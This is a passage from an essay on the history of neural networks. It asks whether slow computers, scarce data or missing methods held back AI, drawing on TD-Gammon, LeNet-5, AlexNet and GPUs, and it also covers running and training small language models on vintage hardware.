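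Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes an early version of TD-Gammon that started with no knowledge of strategy and still played better than comparable networks trained on a large collection of expert moves. A later version had 80 hidden units and trained on 1.5 million games. It lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games, according to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995).

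That training took a lot of calculation for its time. If a game has about 60 turns, with 20 possible moves at each, the program had to judge nearly two billion positions. The network had about 16,000 weights, so this would take a workstation doing ten million operations per second about two months, or less if the program skipped inputs that were zero.

TD-Gammon is good evidence that a small network could reach expert level with unlimited examples. But backgammon suits this kind of training unusually well, because the dice lead the program into new positions even when it plays badly. Other researchers later had some success in backgammon with a much simpler method that made random changes to the weights and kept those that won.

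### Signals that fade

NETtalk, ALVINN and TD-Gammon mostly used a single hidden layer. Networks with many layers can build complicated features out of simple ones, but the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. In the small example above, it fell from 0.079 at the output unit to 0.019 one layer back, because the program multiplied it by the slope of the S-shaped curve, which was 0.235. That slope is never more than 0.25, so the signal shrinks at least fourfold at every layer unless large weights make up for this.

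| Layers or steps back | Each factor 0.25 | Each factor 0.9 | Each factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.005 | 117 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^−61 | 0.00003 | 13,781 |

This is the vanishing gradient problem, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. With factors of 0.25, a layer ten steps back learns about a million times more slowly than the output layer. If the output layer needs three days of training, the earlier layer would need more than 8,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast would still need eight years. Factors above one cause the opposite problem, because the corrections become so large that they ruin the weights.

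Badly chosen starting weights made this worse. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs of about +1 or −1, and its weights start as random numbers between −1 and 1. Its total is then typically about 6 in size, where the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of only 0.003. If the weights start between −0.01 and 0.01 instead, the total is about 0.06 and the input signal nearly disappears after a few layers. A good range depends on the square root of the number of inputs. LeCun's group apparently used such a rule in 1989, but many others picked a range by trial and error. NETtalk's weights started between −0.3 and 0.3.

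The problem was especially bad in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own results back in. To learn that the first word of a text affects the hundredth, the error signal has to travel back through about a hundred steps. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, or LSTM, which gives the network memory cells that carry their contents from step to step with a weight of exactly 1, so a signal can cross a hundred steps unchanged. Other units, called gates, learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it. On artificial tests, LSTM networks learned connections across more than 1,000 steps.

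The increases in computer speed that people expected in the 1990s would not have improved work on long sequences as much as LSTM did, so McCarthy's complaint about missing ideas fits this part of the history well. But LSTM had existed for years before it became standard in speech recognition and translation in the 2010s, when companies had far more recordings, text and computing power to train it with.

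### LeNet-5 and a rival that did as well

LeCun's group kept enlarging its digit reader and in 1998 published LeNet-5 in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. The network had about 60,000 adjustable weights and trained on 60,000 images. Training took two to three days on one 200-megahertz processor of a Silicon Graphics server.

| System | Adjustable weights | Training examples | Machine | Training time |
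|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, 1987 | 18,629 | 1,024 words | VAX-11/780 | a few days |
| First digit reader, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 images | Sun-4/260 | 3 days |
| Second digit reader, 1989 | 2,578 | 9,840 images | SPARCstation 1 | 3 days |
| ALVINN, first version | about 36,700 | 1,200 artificial images | Warp | 30 to 45 minutes |
| ALVINN, 1990 | about 5,000 | 200 images at a time | Sun-4 | 5 minutes |
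| TD-Gammon, mid-1990s | about 16,000 | 1.5 million games | workstation | weeks (rough estimate) |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | about 60,000 | 60,000 images | Silicon Graphics server | 2 to 3 days |

Training LeNet-5 took about 40 times as much computation as training the first digit reader, but both runs lasted about three days. The group seems to have used faster machines to train larger networks on more data, with runs as long as it could tolerate. We would expect this if computing power limited progress.

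LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent of its test digits. According to Papernotes' *LeNet*, LeNet-5's strongest competitor was a support vector machine, which misread 1.1 per cent. Support vector machines, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik developed at the same laboratory, place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Their training problem has a single best solution, which the program finds from any starting point, so initial weights and fading signals are not a concern. When also trained on slightly distorted copies of the digits, both methods misread 0.8 per cent.

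Given these results, researchers with a few thousand examples had good reason to choose the support vector machine. LeCun and his colleagues argued in 1998 that neural networks needed less memory and ran faster once trained, and that their advantage would grow with the amount of data. They were right, but few people at the time had datasets large enough to check. LeCun recalls that before the internet, large collections existed only for a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech, because labelling examples was rarely worth the cost.

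### Chips for neural networks

Some groups built special hardware because workstations were slow. Neural networks seemed ideal for it because they tolerate low-precision arithmetic. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had added random errors to NETtalk's weights and concluded that about four bits per weight were enough.

LeCun's colleagues at Bell Laboratories began in 1986 with a grid of 12 by 12 resistors that did multiplication with electric currents. Its weights were fixed, and the circuits that moved data in and out would have cancelled the benefit of its small size. By the early 1990s the group had ANNA, a chip that ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations. ANNA nearly went into commercial machines for reading envelopes and cheques, but engineers chose software on standard signal-processing chips. Within two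 years, general-purpose reprogrammable chips had caught up with ANNA.

ANNA was also better at running trained networks than at training them. Its weights were accurate to six binary digits, which allows 64 values. If those values cover the range from −2 to 2, the correction of 0.019 in the example above rounds to zero, and the weight does not change.

A group at Berkeley concentrated on training. McLellan (2018), in *Accelerating AI*, reports a talk by Krste Asanović, who joined the group as a student. The group's first machine, from about 1989, trained speech networks quickly but cost over $100,000, so the group couldn't give one to each researcher. The group then started on custom chips, but before it finished, the speech researchers wanted a different kind of network that needed different circuits. A more flexible design proved almost impossible to program. The group finally added number-crunching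 circuits to a standard type of processor, which let it use existing software tools. It built 35 boards with the new processor in 1995, and researchers used them until 2004.

Intel also had a neural chip, the 80170. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reprints a column in which the chip's developers admit that nobody at the company knew what to make of it. Researchers were still finding out which network they wanted to run, so they needed machines they could easily reprogram, as Moravec had argued in 1976.

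### Running the 1989 experiment again

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, repeated LeCun's first digit-recognition experiment, from 1989. The original dataset seems to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same number of examples, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The original network had trained for three days on a Sun-4/260. His version took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, and he thought another 100-fold speedup was possible.

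Karpathy then added later inventions one after another, keeping the network about the same size:

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| With a modern procedure for adjusting weights as well | 72 |
| With copies of the images shifted by up to one point as well | 43 |
| With dropout and a simpler curve as well | 32 |
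| The copy with 50,000 training examples and no later methods | 54 |
| 50,000 examples and the later methods together | 24 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Later methods alone cut the mistakes by about 60 per cent. They also needed more passes through the data, so training would have taken about 12 days in 1989 instead of three. Bell Laboratories could have done that, so the hardware of 1989 allowed much better results on this problem than anyone got.

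More data helped less, cutting the error rate by about a third. Karpathy made 100 passes through the 50,000 examples, which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months at the original speed. Karpathy didn't test a much larger network, but expected further large gains to require one. Some later inventions, such as methods that stabilise training, matter mainly in networks far bigger than this one. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

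### Why nobody could test one thing at a time

The better methods would have run on the machines of 1989, but people would have found them very slowly there. Karpathy's table makes technique look like the most serious shortage, at least for small images of digits, but he already knew which inventions to try. Even so, the first made the test result slightly worse and a few others brought no real gain. If finding the useful ones took 50 training runs, the search would take a few hours on the laptop, at 90 seconds to six minutes a run, and five to twenty months on the Sun, at 3 to 12 days a run.

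Slow computers also helped a mistaken belief about neural networks persist. In a 2015 review quoted by Cadence, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that most machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s. They attributed this partly to a fear that training would get stuck at poor solutions where every small change makes things worse. In practice, this problem is rare in large networks but more common in small ones, which were all that most researchers had the computing power to train. Their experience therefore gave them little reason to doubt the theory.

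More computing power would not have been enough on its own. Around 1990, researchers ran backpropagation on the GF11, an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors that physicists had designed to study subatomic particles. It trained NETtalk at 900 million connections per second. At that rate, LeCun's three-day run would have taken about 12 seconds. But with the modern measure of error, Karpathy's copy got all 7,291 training digits right and still misread 87 new ones, so it had nothing more to learn from the same pictures. A laboratory with a GF11 would have needed far more examples. Few funders would have paid people to label a million photographs for a method that seemed no better than its rivals on a few thousand.

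The claim that computing power was the bottleneck therefore holds for this period, but in a weaker form than Moravec's 1976 version. Researchers could have done much better on small problems with the machines they had, and LSTM solved a problem that faster machines could not. For larger problems, lack of computing power looks like the most basic of the three shortages, because it limited how quickly researchers could improve their methods and gave them little reason to collect more data. LeCun thinks it also affected their imagination: "The tools at our disposal fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit."

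Reading cheques was one of the few jobs for which a company had enough of all three. By the late 1990s, while most researchers were ignoring neural networks, the system LeCun's team had developed read between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States.

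## What made deep learning succeed around 2012

In 2012 a neural network won the main competition in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a year or two most computer vision researchers had switched to such networks. Training networks with many layers became known as deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986 and also worked on the winning network, later gave four reasons why success had taken so long:

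- Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers started the weights at badly chosen values.
- They used the wrong kind of unit.

People usually quote Hinton's later talks on why backpropagation had worked poorly before, but he gave an earlier explanation in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course. In it he said that computers had been only thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. He also blamed starting weights that were too small, but not the type of unit the networks used. "It was a practical limitation not a theoretical one," he said, and showed his students a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel of Bell Laboratories and Vladimir Vapnik. Jackel wrongly bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why large networks trained with backpropagation worked, and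 Vapnik wrongly bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them.

The larger figure for computers fits the record. Based on a count of its connections, the 2012 network took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, nearly three million times as much as LeCun's second digit reader of 1989. Training took five or six days, compared with three for LeCun's network, so the 2012 hardware did useful work about 1.5 million times as fast. The 2012 network had about 120 times as many training pictures, which is closer to Hinton's earlier figure for data.

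Hinton had not always blamed slow computers. In the summary of an earlier talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he wrote that deep networks fell out of favour because labelled data was scarce and the weights were hard to optimise. His remedy was pre-training, which he and his colleagues had introduced in 2006. Each layer learns in turn from unlabelled data, which gives the network good starting weights. Backpropagation then adjusts those weights using fewer labelled examples. In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton argued that vision systems would probably need about a trillion weights and would therefore have to learn from unlabelled pictures. He later told an interviewer, according to a transcript on VoiceTube, that he and others had thought their algorithms were wrong, but "it was mainly a question of scale". Hinton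 drew up his list of causes after deep learning had succeeded, so the experiments of those years are better evidence.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that draws the pictures in computer games. It calculates the colour of about a million points on the screen many times a second, using the same instructions for each. An ordinary processor uses much of its circuitry to store data for quick access and to determine which instruction comes next, while a GPU uses more of its circuitry for arithmetic. Nvidia's GTX 280, a card for desktop computers, had 240 small processors.

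Computing a layer of a neural network is the same kind of work. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes a million multiplications, and no unit has to wait for another's result. The program can also process a batch of examples together, so it uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. A Lisp program gains much less from such a chip, because each step usually depends on the result of the previous one.

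Spreading the work over many ordinary computers was harder, because each adjustment of the weights depends on the one before, so the computers have to exchange results constantly. GPUs were also difficult to program until 2007, because programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write general-purpose programs for its cards in a language resembling C.

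In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used a GTX 280 graphics card for pre-training. For a layer with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the computer's dual-core processor needed about 35 hours. A four-layer network with 100 million weights took around a day instead of several weeks. The networks in four recent publications they looked at had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. But they measured only speed, so they did not show that the larger networks recognised anything better.

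For large networks, GPUs had far more than the tenfold advantage that Moravec thought special hardware needed. Game players had already paid for most of GPU development.

### A record with old methods

The strongest evidence that hardware was the deciding factor came a year later. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used plain backpropagation, without pre-training or convolution, on the 60,000 digits that LeCun's group had used for LeNet-5. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. Before each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and distorted every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. After 114.5 hours of training on a GTX 280 graphics card, the network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, then the lowest published error rate.

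The GPU made training about 40 times faster. Without it, the run would have taken more than six months on the same computer. Cireşan and colleagues thought processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on these digits, so the run would have taken more than ten years on a late-1990s machine. They suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), one of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, credited the record mainly to the GPU.

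The record improved only slightly on the previous best results of 39 and 40 mistakes, and a difference of four or five digits in 10,000 could easily be luck. A convolutional network had made the 40 mistakes in 2003, before GPUs were easy to program. So the GPU allowed a plain network to match a cleverly designed one.

The methods were also better than "plain" suggests. Cireşan and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve that made error signals fade in the 1980s with one from LeCun's group that had a slope of up to 1.14, and they started their weights between −0.05 and 0.05. In a layer of 1,000 units, these choices keep the error signal at roughly the same strength at each step back, which is close to ideal. Starting weights a tenth as large would have shrunk the signal about tenfold per layer, or a hundred thousandfold over five layers, and a chip 40 times as fast could not have made up for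 that. The experiment is good evidence that slow computers had held back networks of this size, provided that researchers had also avoided the last two mistakes on Hinton's list.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Distorting 60,000 pictures can provide enough variety to train a network on digits, but distorting a photograph of one breed of cat doesn't produce a photograph of another, so recognizing photographs required larger collections. Until the late 2000s, labelled collections of photographs held tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues then built ImageNet, which grew to over 15 million photographs from the web in about 22,000 categories. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, to label the photographs. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. An entry's answer counted as correct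 if the right label was among its five best guesses.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network now known as AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The entry got 15.3 per cent of the test pictures wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the competition's pictures got 18.2 per cent wrong, which would still have won by eight points.

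All the entrants had the same training pictures, so ImageNet alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested several of their techniques separately, mostly on the 2010 competition:

| Technique | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise | A small test network learned six times as fast |
| About twice as many detectors in most convolutional layers, spread over two GPUs | 1.2 percentage points fewer errors |
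| Damping a unit when others at the same position respond strongly | 1.2 points fewer |
| Overlapping the blocks that the network summarises | 0.3 points fewer |
| Averaging the guesses for ten versions of each test picture | 1.3 points fewer |
| Training on shifted and mirrored copies | Without it, the network overfitted badly |
| Dropout | Without it, the network overfitted badly |

A network overfits when it memorises its training pictures and does poorly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report error rates without shifted copies or without dropout, the two techniques that may have mattered most. The effects in the middle four rows add up to four points, half of AlexNet's lead as a single network, although such effects rarely add up exactly. Much of the rest presumably came simply from training a large convolutional network on a million pictures. Using a second GPU to make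 the network bigger helped about as much as the damping technique, so hardware looks like one improvement among several in this table.

Rectified units look more important when we ask whether anyone could have trained AlexNet without GPUs. If each GPU was as fast as 40 ordinary processors, as in the digit experiment, one processor would have needed more than a year. With the older units, it might have needed six times as long, or about seven years. Rectified units, which take one line of code to implement, keep a slope of 1 whenever their total input is positive, so the error signal passes through them at full strength. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older units. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, a sixfold gain equals about four years of hardware progress.

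Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, gave hardware and data different weight at different times. In 2012 they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In an epilogue five years later, they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

A project at Google supports the epilogue. Le and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, complained that researchers had to shrink their networks and datasets to keep training time practical. They used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion weights on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units learned to respond to cats, and the network set a record on a harder version of the ImageNet task. But it was AlexNet, trained on labelled pictures with two graphics cards, that persuaded the field. Google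 had plenty of computing power and used it for learning without labels, as Hinton's earlier talks had recommended.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Ordinary processors suited symbolic AI, which follows rules and branches, but were poor at the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Progress on neural networks therefore had to wait for a chip that engineers had designed for games. Hooker thinks the risk of good ideas losing out for lack of suitable hardware is growing, because companies now build chips specially for today's neural networks. She gives capsule networks, a design of Hinton's, as a possible example, because their operations run badly on such chips.

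The measurements by Raina and colleagues show the effect within a single experiment. They ran several kinds of learning on the same card and compared it with the same dual-core processor:

| Kind of learning | Speed-up from the GPU |
|---|---|
| Fully connected layer, 45 million weights | 73 times |
| Fully connected layer, 0.6 million weights | 13 times |
| Layer whose units each see only a patch of the picture | 9 to 10 times |
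| Sparse coding, a rival way of learning features | 5 to 15 times |

Sparse coding sped up even this much only because Raina and colleagues devised a new algorithm that suited the graphics card. A researcher choosing between the two approaches in 2009 would have found that large, fully connected networks had become much faster to test, whether or not they were the better idea.

Treating compute as one quantity hides the effect of switching to GPUs. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about 40,000 times as fast between 1989 and 2012. AlexNet's hardware trained networks about 1.5 million times as fast as LeCun's workstation had, and the remaining factor of nearly 40 is about what we would expect from the switch to GPUs. A forecaster extending Moravec's chart of MIPS would have missed that factor. The kind of machine mattered just as much at Google's scale. *Deep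 learning with COTS HPC systems* distinguishes "scaling out" to many computers from "scaling up" with GPUs, and reports training networks with a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs.

Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on hardware that suited them. The word "lottery" also exaggerates the role of luck, since researchers adapt their ideas to the machines they have. Krizhevsky and colleagues, for example, split AlexNet into halves that exchanged data only at certain layers, so that it would fit on two graphics cards. For neural networks, Hooker's account strengthens the bottleneck claim, because the kind of computing power they needed was scarcer than MIPS ratings suggest. But it weakens the forecasting claim, because a given increase in speed may help one method greatly and another hardly at all.

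### Could it have happened in 2002?

A rich funder could have bought enough computing power ten years earlier. Japan's Earth Simulator, which opened in 2002 for climate research, ran at about 36 trillion operations a second on a standard test. At a tenth of that speed, it would have trained AlexNet in a day and a half. Even IBM's GF11, from around 1990, would have needed less than three years if it had kept up the rate it reached on NETtalk.

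A large set of labelled training pictures could also have been built in the early 2000s. Google's image search covered about 250 million pictures when it opened in 2001. If each of 1.2 million training pictures took six judgements of five seconds, counting rejected candidates and double-checking, labelling them would have taken 10,000 hours. At $10 an hour, that would have cost $100,000, a small fraction of the price of a supercomputer. Convolutional networks were already reading cheques, and rectified units and dropout are simple enough that somebody could have thought of them in 2002.

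The strongest reason for doubt is that somebody would have had to find the right combination first. Fifty trial runs would have occupied the whole Earth Simulator for about two and a half months, when its owners needed it for climate models. Most vision experts would have advised against the attempt. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators as late as about 2012, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Even people who believed in neural networks would probably have used the computing time for something else, as Google did with its 16,000 cores.

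On balance, a network like AlexNet was technically possible in 2002 but very unlikely. Cheap hardware mattered mainly because it changed who could run the experiment. By 2012, two graduate students and their supervisor could test an unpopular idea on two graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars each, without first having to convince anyone that it would work.

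## Whether old computers would have sufficed with better programs

McCarthy claimed in 2007 that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for intelligence if people had known how to program them. In 1977 a well-equipped AI laboratory had a KL10, which ran at about 1.5 MIPS and gave a program about a megabyte of memory. No laboratory of the 1970s could have trained AlexNet, but this does not refute his claim, because the right program might look nothing like AlexNet.

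"Fast enough" could mean that an old computer could run an intelligent program, that it could train one from examples, or that people who had only old computers could have discovered one. McCarthy supposes that the discovery has been made ("if only we knew"), so his claim is about running and perhaps training the program. The claim that AI research stagnated for lack of computing power is largely about discovery, so both claims could be true.

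### Chess on a desktop computer of 1994

Chess gives the cleanest test of whether old computers could have run better programs, because programmers have kept improving the software and ratings measure how well it plays. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes thousands of games that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. The essay uses old benchmark results to convert each speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Stockfish still played at Garry Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, at 68 MIPS, which is slightly slower than the 70 MIPS of a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a chip that went on sale in 1994.

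With this software, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, using less than a forty-thousandth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to Deep Blue. McCarthy expected chess programs to need far less computation once people better understood the mechanisms of play, and the computation needed did fall. But Stockfish still examines hundreds of thousands of positions per move at this speed, so its programmers probably did not find the mechanisms he had in mind.

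The author limited how many positions Stockfish could examine instead of running it on a real 486, and left it with a modern amount of memory. The extra memory probably matters little, since *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by the same author, puts the effect of memory size on Stockfish at only a few Elo points.

A bigger problem for McCarthy is that the 486 was about 45 times as fast as a KL10, a difference of five or six halvings in speed. If each halving lowers the program's rating by 100 to 200 points, as is typical for chess programs at low speeds, Stockfish on a KL10 would play somewhere between a good club player and a master. That would have been impressive in 1977, but far below the world champion. *Measuring hardware overhang* likewise found that the advantage of modern software, equivalent to at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, shrinks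 on the 386 computers of the 1980s.

### Language models on old machines

Hobbyists and small companies have also run language models on old computers. These models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. To predict the next word fragment, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier fragment is and gives more weight to information from the more relevant ones. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

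Yeo (2025) ran small models under DOS on computers as old as a 486, and EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a similar experiment on a Pentium II with 128 megabytes of memory. AIToolly (2026) reports a transformer running on an unmodified Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer. SupraLabs quotes a user who ran its model on a 1999 Athlon.

| Computer | Parameters | Word fragments per second | Output |
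|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, 1 MHz | 25,000 | one a minute | Broken sentences |
| 486, 66 MHz | 260,000 | 2.08 | Very simple stories |
| Pentium II | 260,000 | 39 | Very simple stories |
| Pentium II | 15 million | 1.03 | Simple stories |
| Athlon, 1 GHz | 50 million | 1.3 | "somewhat silly and inconsistent" text |
| Pentium II | 1 billion | 0.0093 | None, since the speed is an estimate from a partial run |

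The 486 had 32 megabytes of memory, too little to load the 15-million-parameter model, which takes 60 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The Commodore's programmer expected the broken sentences. In *Soul Player C64* (adunk, 2026), a discussion thread about the project, a commenter quotes the programmer's explanation that "the architecture works at this scale" and doubts it. The models that ran in full are all of little use beyond short, simple text. All of these computers except the Commodore were far faster than a KL10.

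These projects only ran models already trained on modern hardware. dbrll's *ATTN/11* describes training a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has 1,216 parameters and learned to reverse a list of eight digits, making no mistakes after 350 training steps, or five and a half minutes. Reversing a list is trivial for an ordinary program, as Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) notes.

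Better programming made the project's training about 70 times faster. A first version in Fortran would have needed about 6.5 hours. dbrll then chose a separate step size for each part of the network, replaced fractional arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and looked up exponentials in a table. But dbrll knew in advance that transformers can learn this task, and checked the method on a modern computer before writing the final program.

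### A billion parameters at one MIPS

Llama 3.2 1B, the largest model in the table, has about a billion parameters. It is small by current standards but can answer simple questions in ordinary language. Arithmetic shows what a 1-MIPS computer with a megabyte of memory could have done with a model that size.

To produce one word fragment, the program does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about two billion operations. At one operation per instruction, this takes about 33 minutes. A reply of 100 fragments takes more than two days.

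Assuming one operation per instruction is optimistic. Yeo's 486 did only about 1.1 million operations a second on the smallest story model, although a 486 of that speed should reach about 46 MIPS by the rating in *Measuring hardware overhang*. At that rate, about 40 instructions per operation, the 1-MIPS machine would need nearly a day for each fragment.

At one byte per parameter, the model would fill a gigabyte, a thousand times the machine's memory, but the program could keep the parameters on disk and read through them once per fragment. Storing them would take three or four of the largest drives of the mid-1970s. If the drives delivered a megabyte a second, each read-through would take 17 minutes, less time than the calculation. So somebody in 1977 could have run such a model, but too slowly for conversation or for steering a robot.

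Training is another matter. The rule of six operations per parameter for each fragment, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, also use, allows two for the prediction and four for backpropagation. With 20 billion fragments of text, the total is

6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations,

which would take nearly four million years at 1 MIPS.

An old computer could have trained a much smaller model. If we reduce the parameters and the text in the same proportion, the work falls with the square of the reduction. A year at 1 MIPS would then be enough to train a model of about 500,000 parameters, twice the size of the story model on Yeo's 486, on 10 million fragments. dbrll's program keeps about eight bytes per parameter during training, so the network would take four megabytes, and the computer would have to keep swapping parts of it to disk. Smaller networks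 would have been even easier to train. Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 digit reader showed that better methods would have helped on the machines of that time.

### How small a capable model can be

Nobody has shown that an intelligent program needs a billion parameters, and the number needed for a given ability has been falling quickly. Xiao and colleagues measure this with "capability density". They first work out how a family of reference models improves with size. A model's density is the size of the reference model that would score equally well, divided by the model's own size. A model with 2 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

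Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* summarises the team's November 2025 version of the law, which covers 51 open models. From February 2023 to April 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, so the size needed for a given score fell about elevenfold a year. At that pace, the size needed to match a billion-parameter model would fall to a million parameters in about three years, small enough to fit in a KL10's memory.

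That extrapolation depends on what the scores measure. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 61 per cent in August 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of October 2024, scored 60 per cent, and GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31 per cent in 2023. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, the Tencent model scored 52 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

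Many of the best small models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they need less memory than large models but not necessarily less calculation. At 1 MIPS, a model with 4.2 billion parameters would take more than two hours to produce each word fragment. An answer that needed 5,000 fragments of reasoning would take about 16 months.

Factual knowledge does seem to require a minimum amount of storage. A program can't work out the year an obscure university opened, so it has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, from easy to extremely obscure. If facts compressed as quickly as the density trend implies, the score for a model of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Among 100 open models, it rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

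Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, found that nearly a tenth of the original questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and showed that Li's estimates of undisclosed model sizes were unreliable. With corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the flat trend in factual recall held up in every check they tried. They pointed out that this result doesn't refute the density trend in general, which was never meant to cover obscure facts, but they called the original density paper "very suspect" without explaining why.

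Li cites experiments that suggest a network can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and estimates that a founding year takes about nine bits. A megabyte holds a million one-byte parameters, so a network of that size could store at most a few hundred thousand such facts, even if it did nothing else. That is fewer than the million entries that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought common sense required.

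This limits what a program can know without looking anything up, but an old computer could have kept its facts on disk. Nobody has found a comparable minimum size for reasoning. If reasoning fits in a very small program, McCarthy could still be right.

### How people find small programs

The existence of a good small model doesn't show that people could have found it without big computers. Many small models are made by distillation, which trains them on the output of a larger one. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scores 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while a version that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model, scores 62. Even the story models on the 486 and Pentium II learned from children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated. A laboratory in 1977 could perhaps have trained such a network in a year, but it would have needed another source for millions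 of words of suitable stories.

Distillation can't explain the whole trend. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by distilling or pruning a larger one usually had lower density than the original. But developers can also use large models to write and filter training text, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to a given small model.

A contest in 2026 shows how much computing power can go into finding a small model. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a language model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most 10 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. Judges measured the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of new text, so a lower score was better. CodeSOTA puts OpenAI's starting model at 1.2244 bits and the best entry it lists at 1.0565, about 14 per cent lower. The models remained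 limited. *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest by leon2k2k2k, opens with what appears to be one model's cake recipe, which calls for "an infinite wooden cake".

If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, one 10-minute run took about 2 × 10^18 operations, which would take a 1-MIPS computer about 60,000 years. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed 2,037 submissions. OpenAI says that coding agents shaped the contest, so large language models helped people find better small ones.

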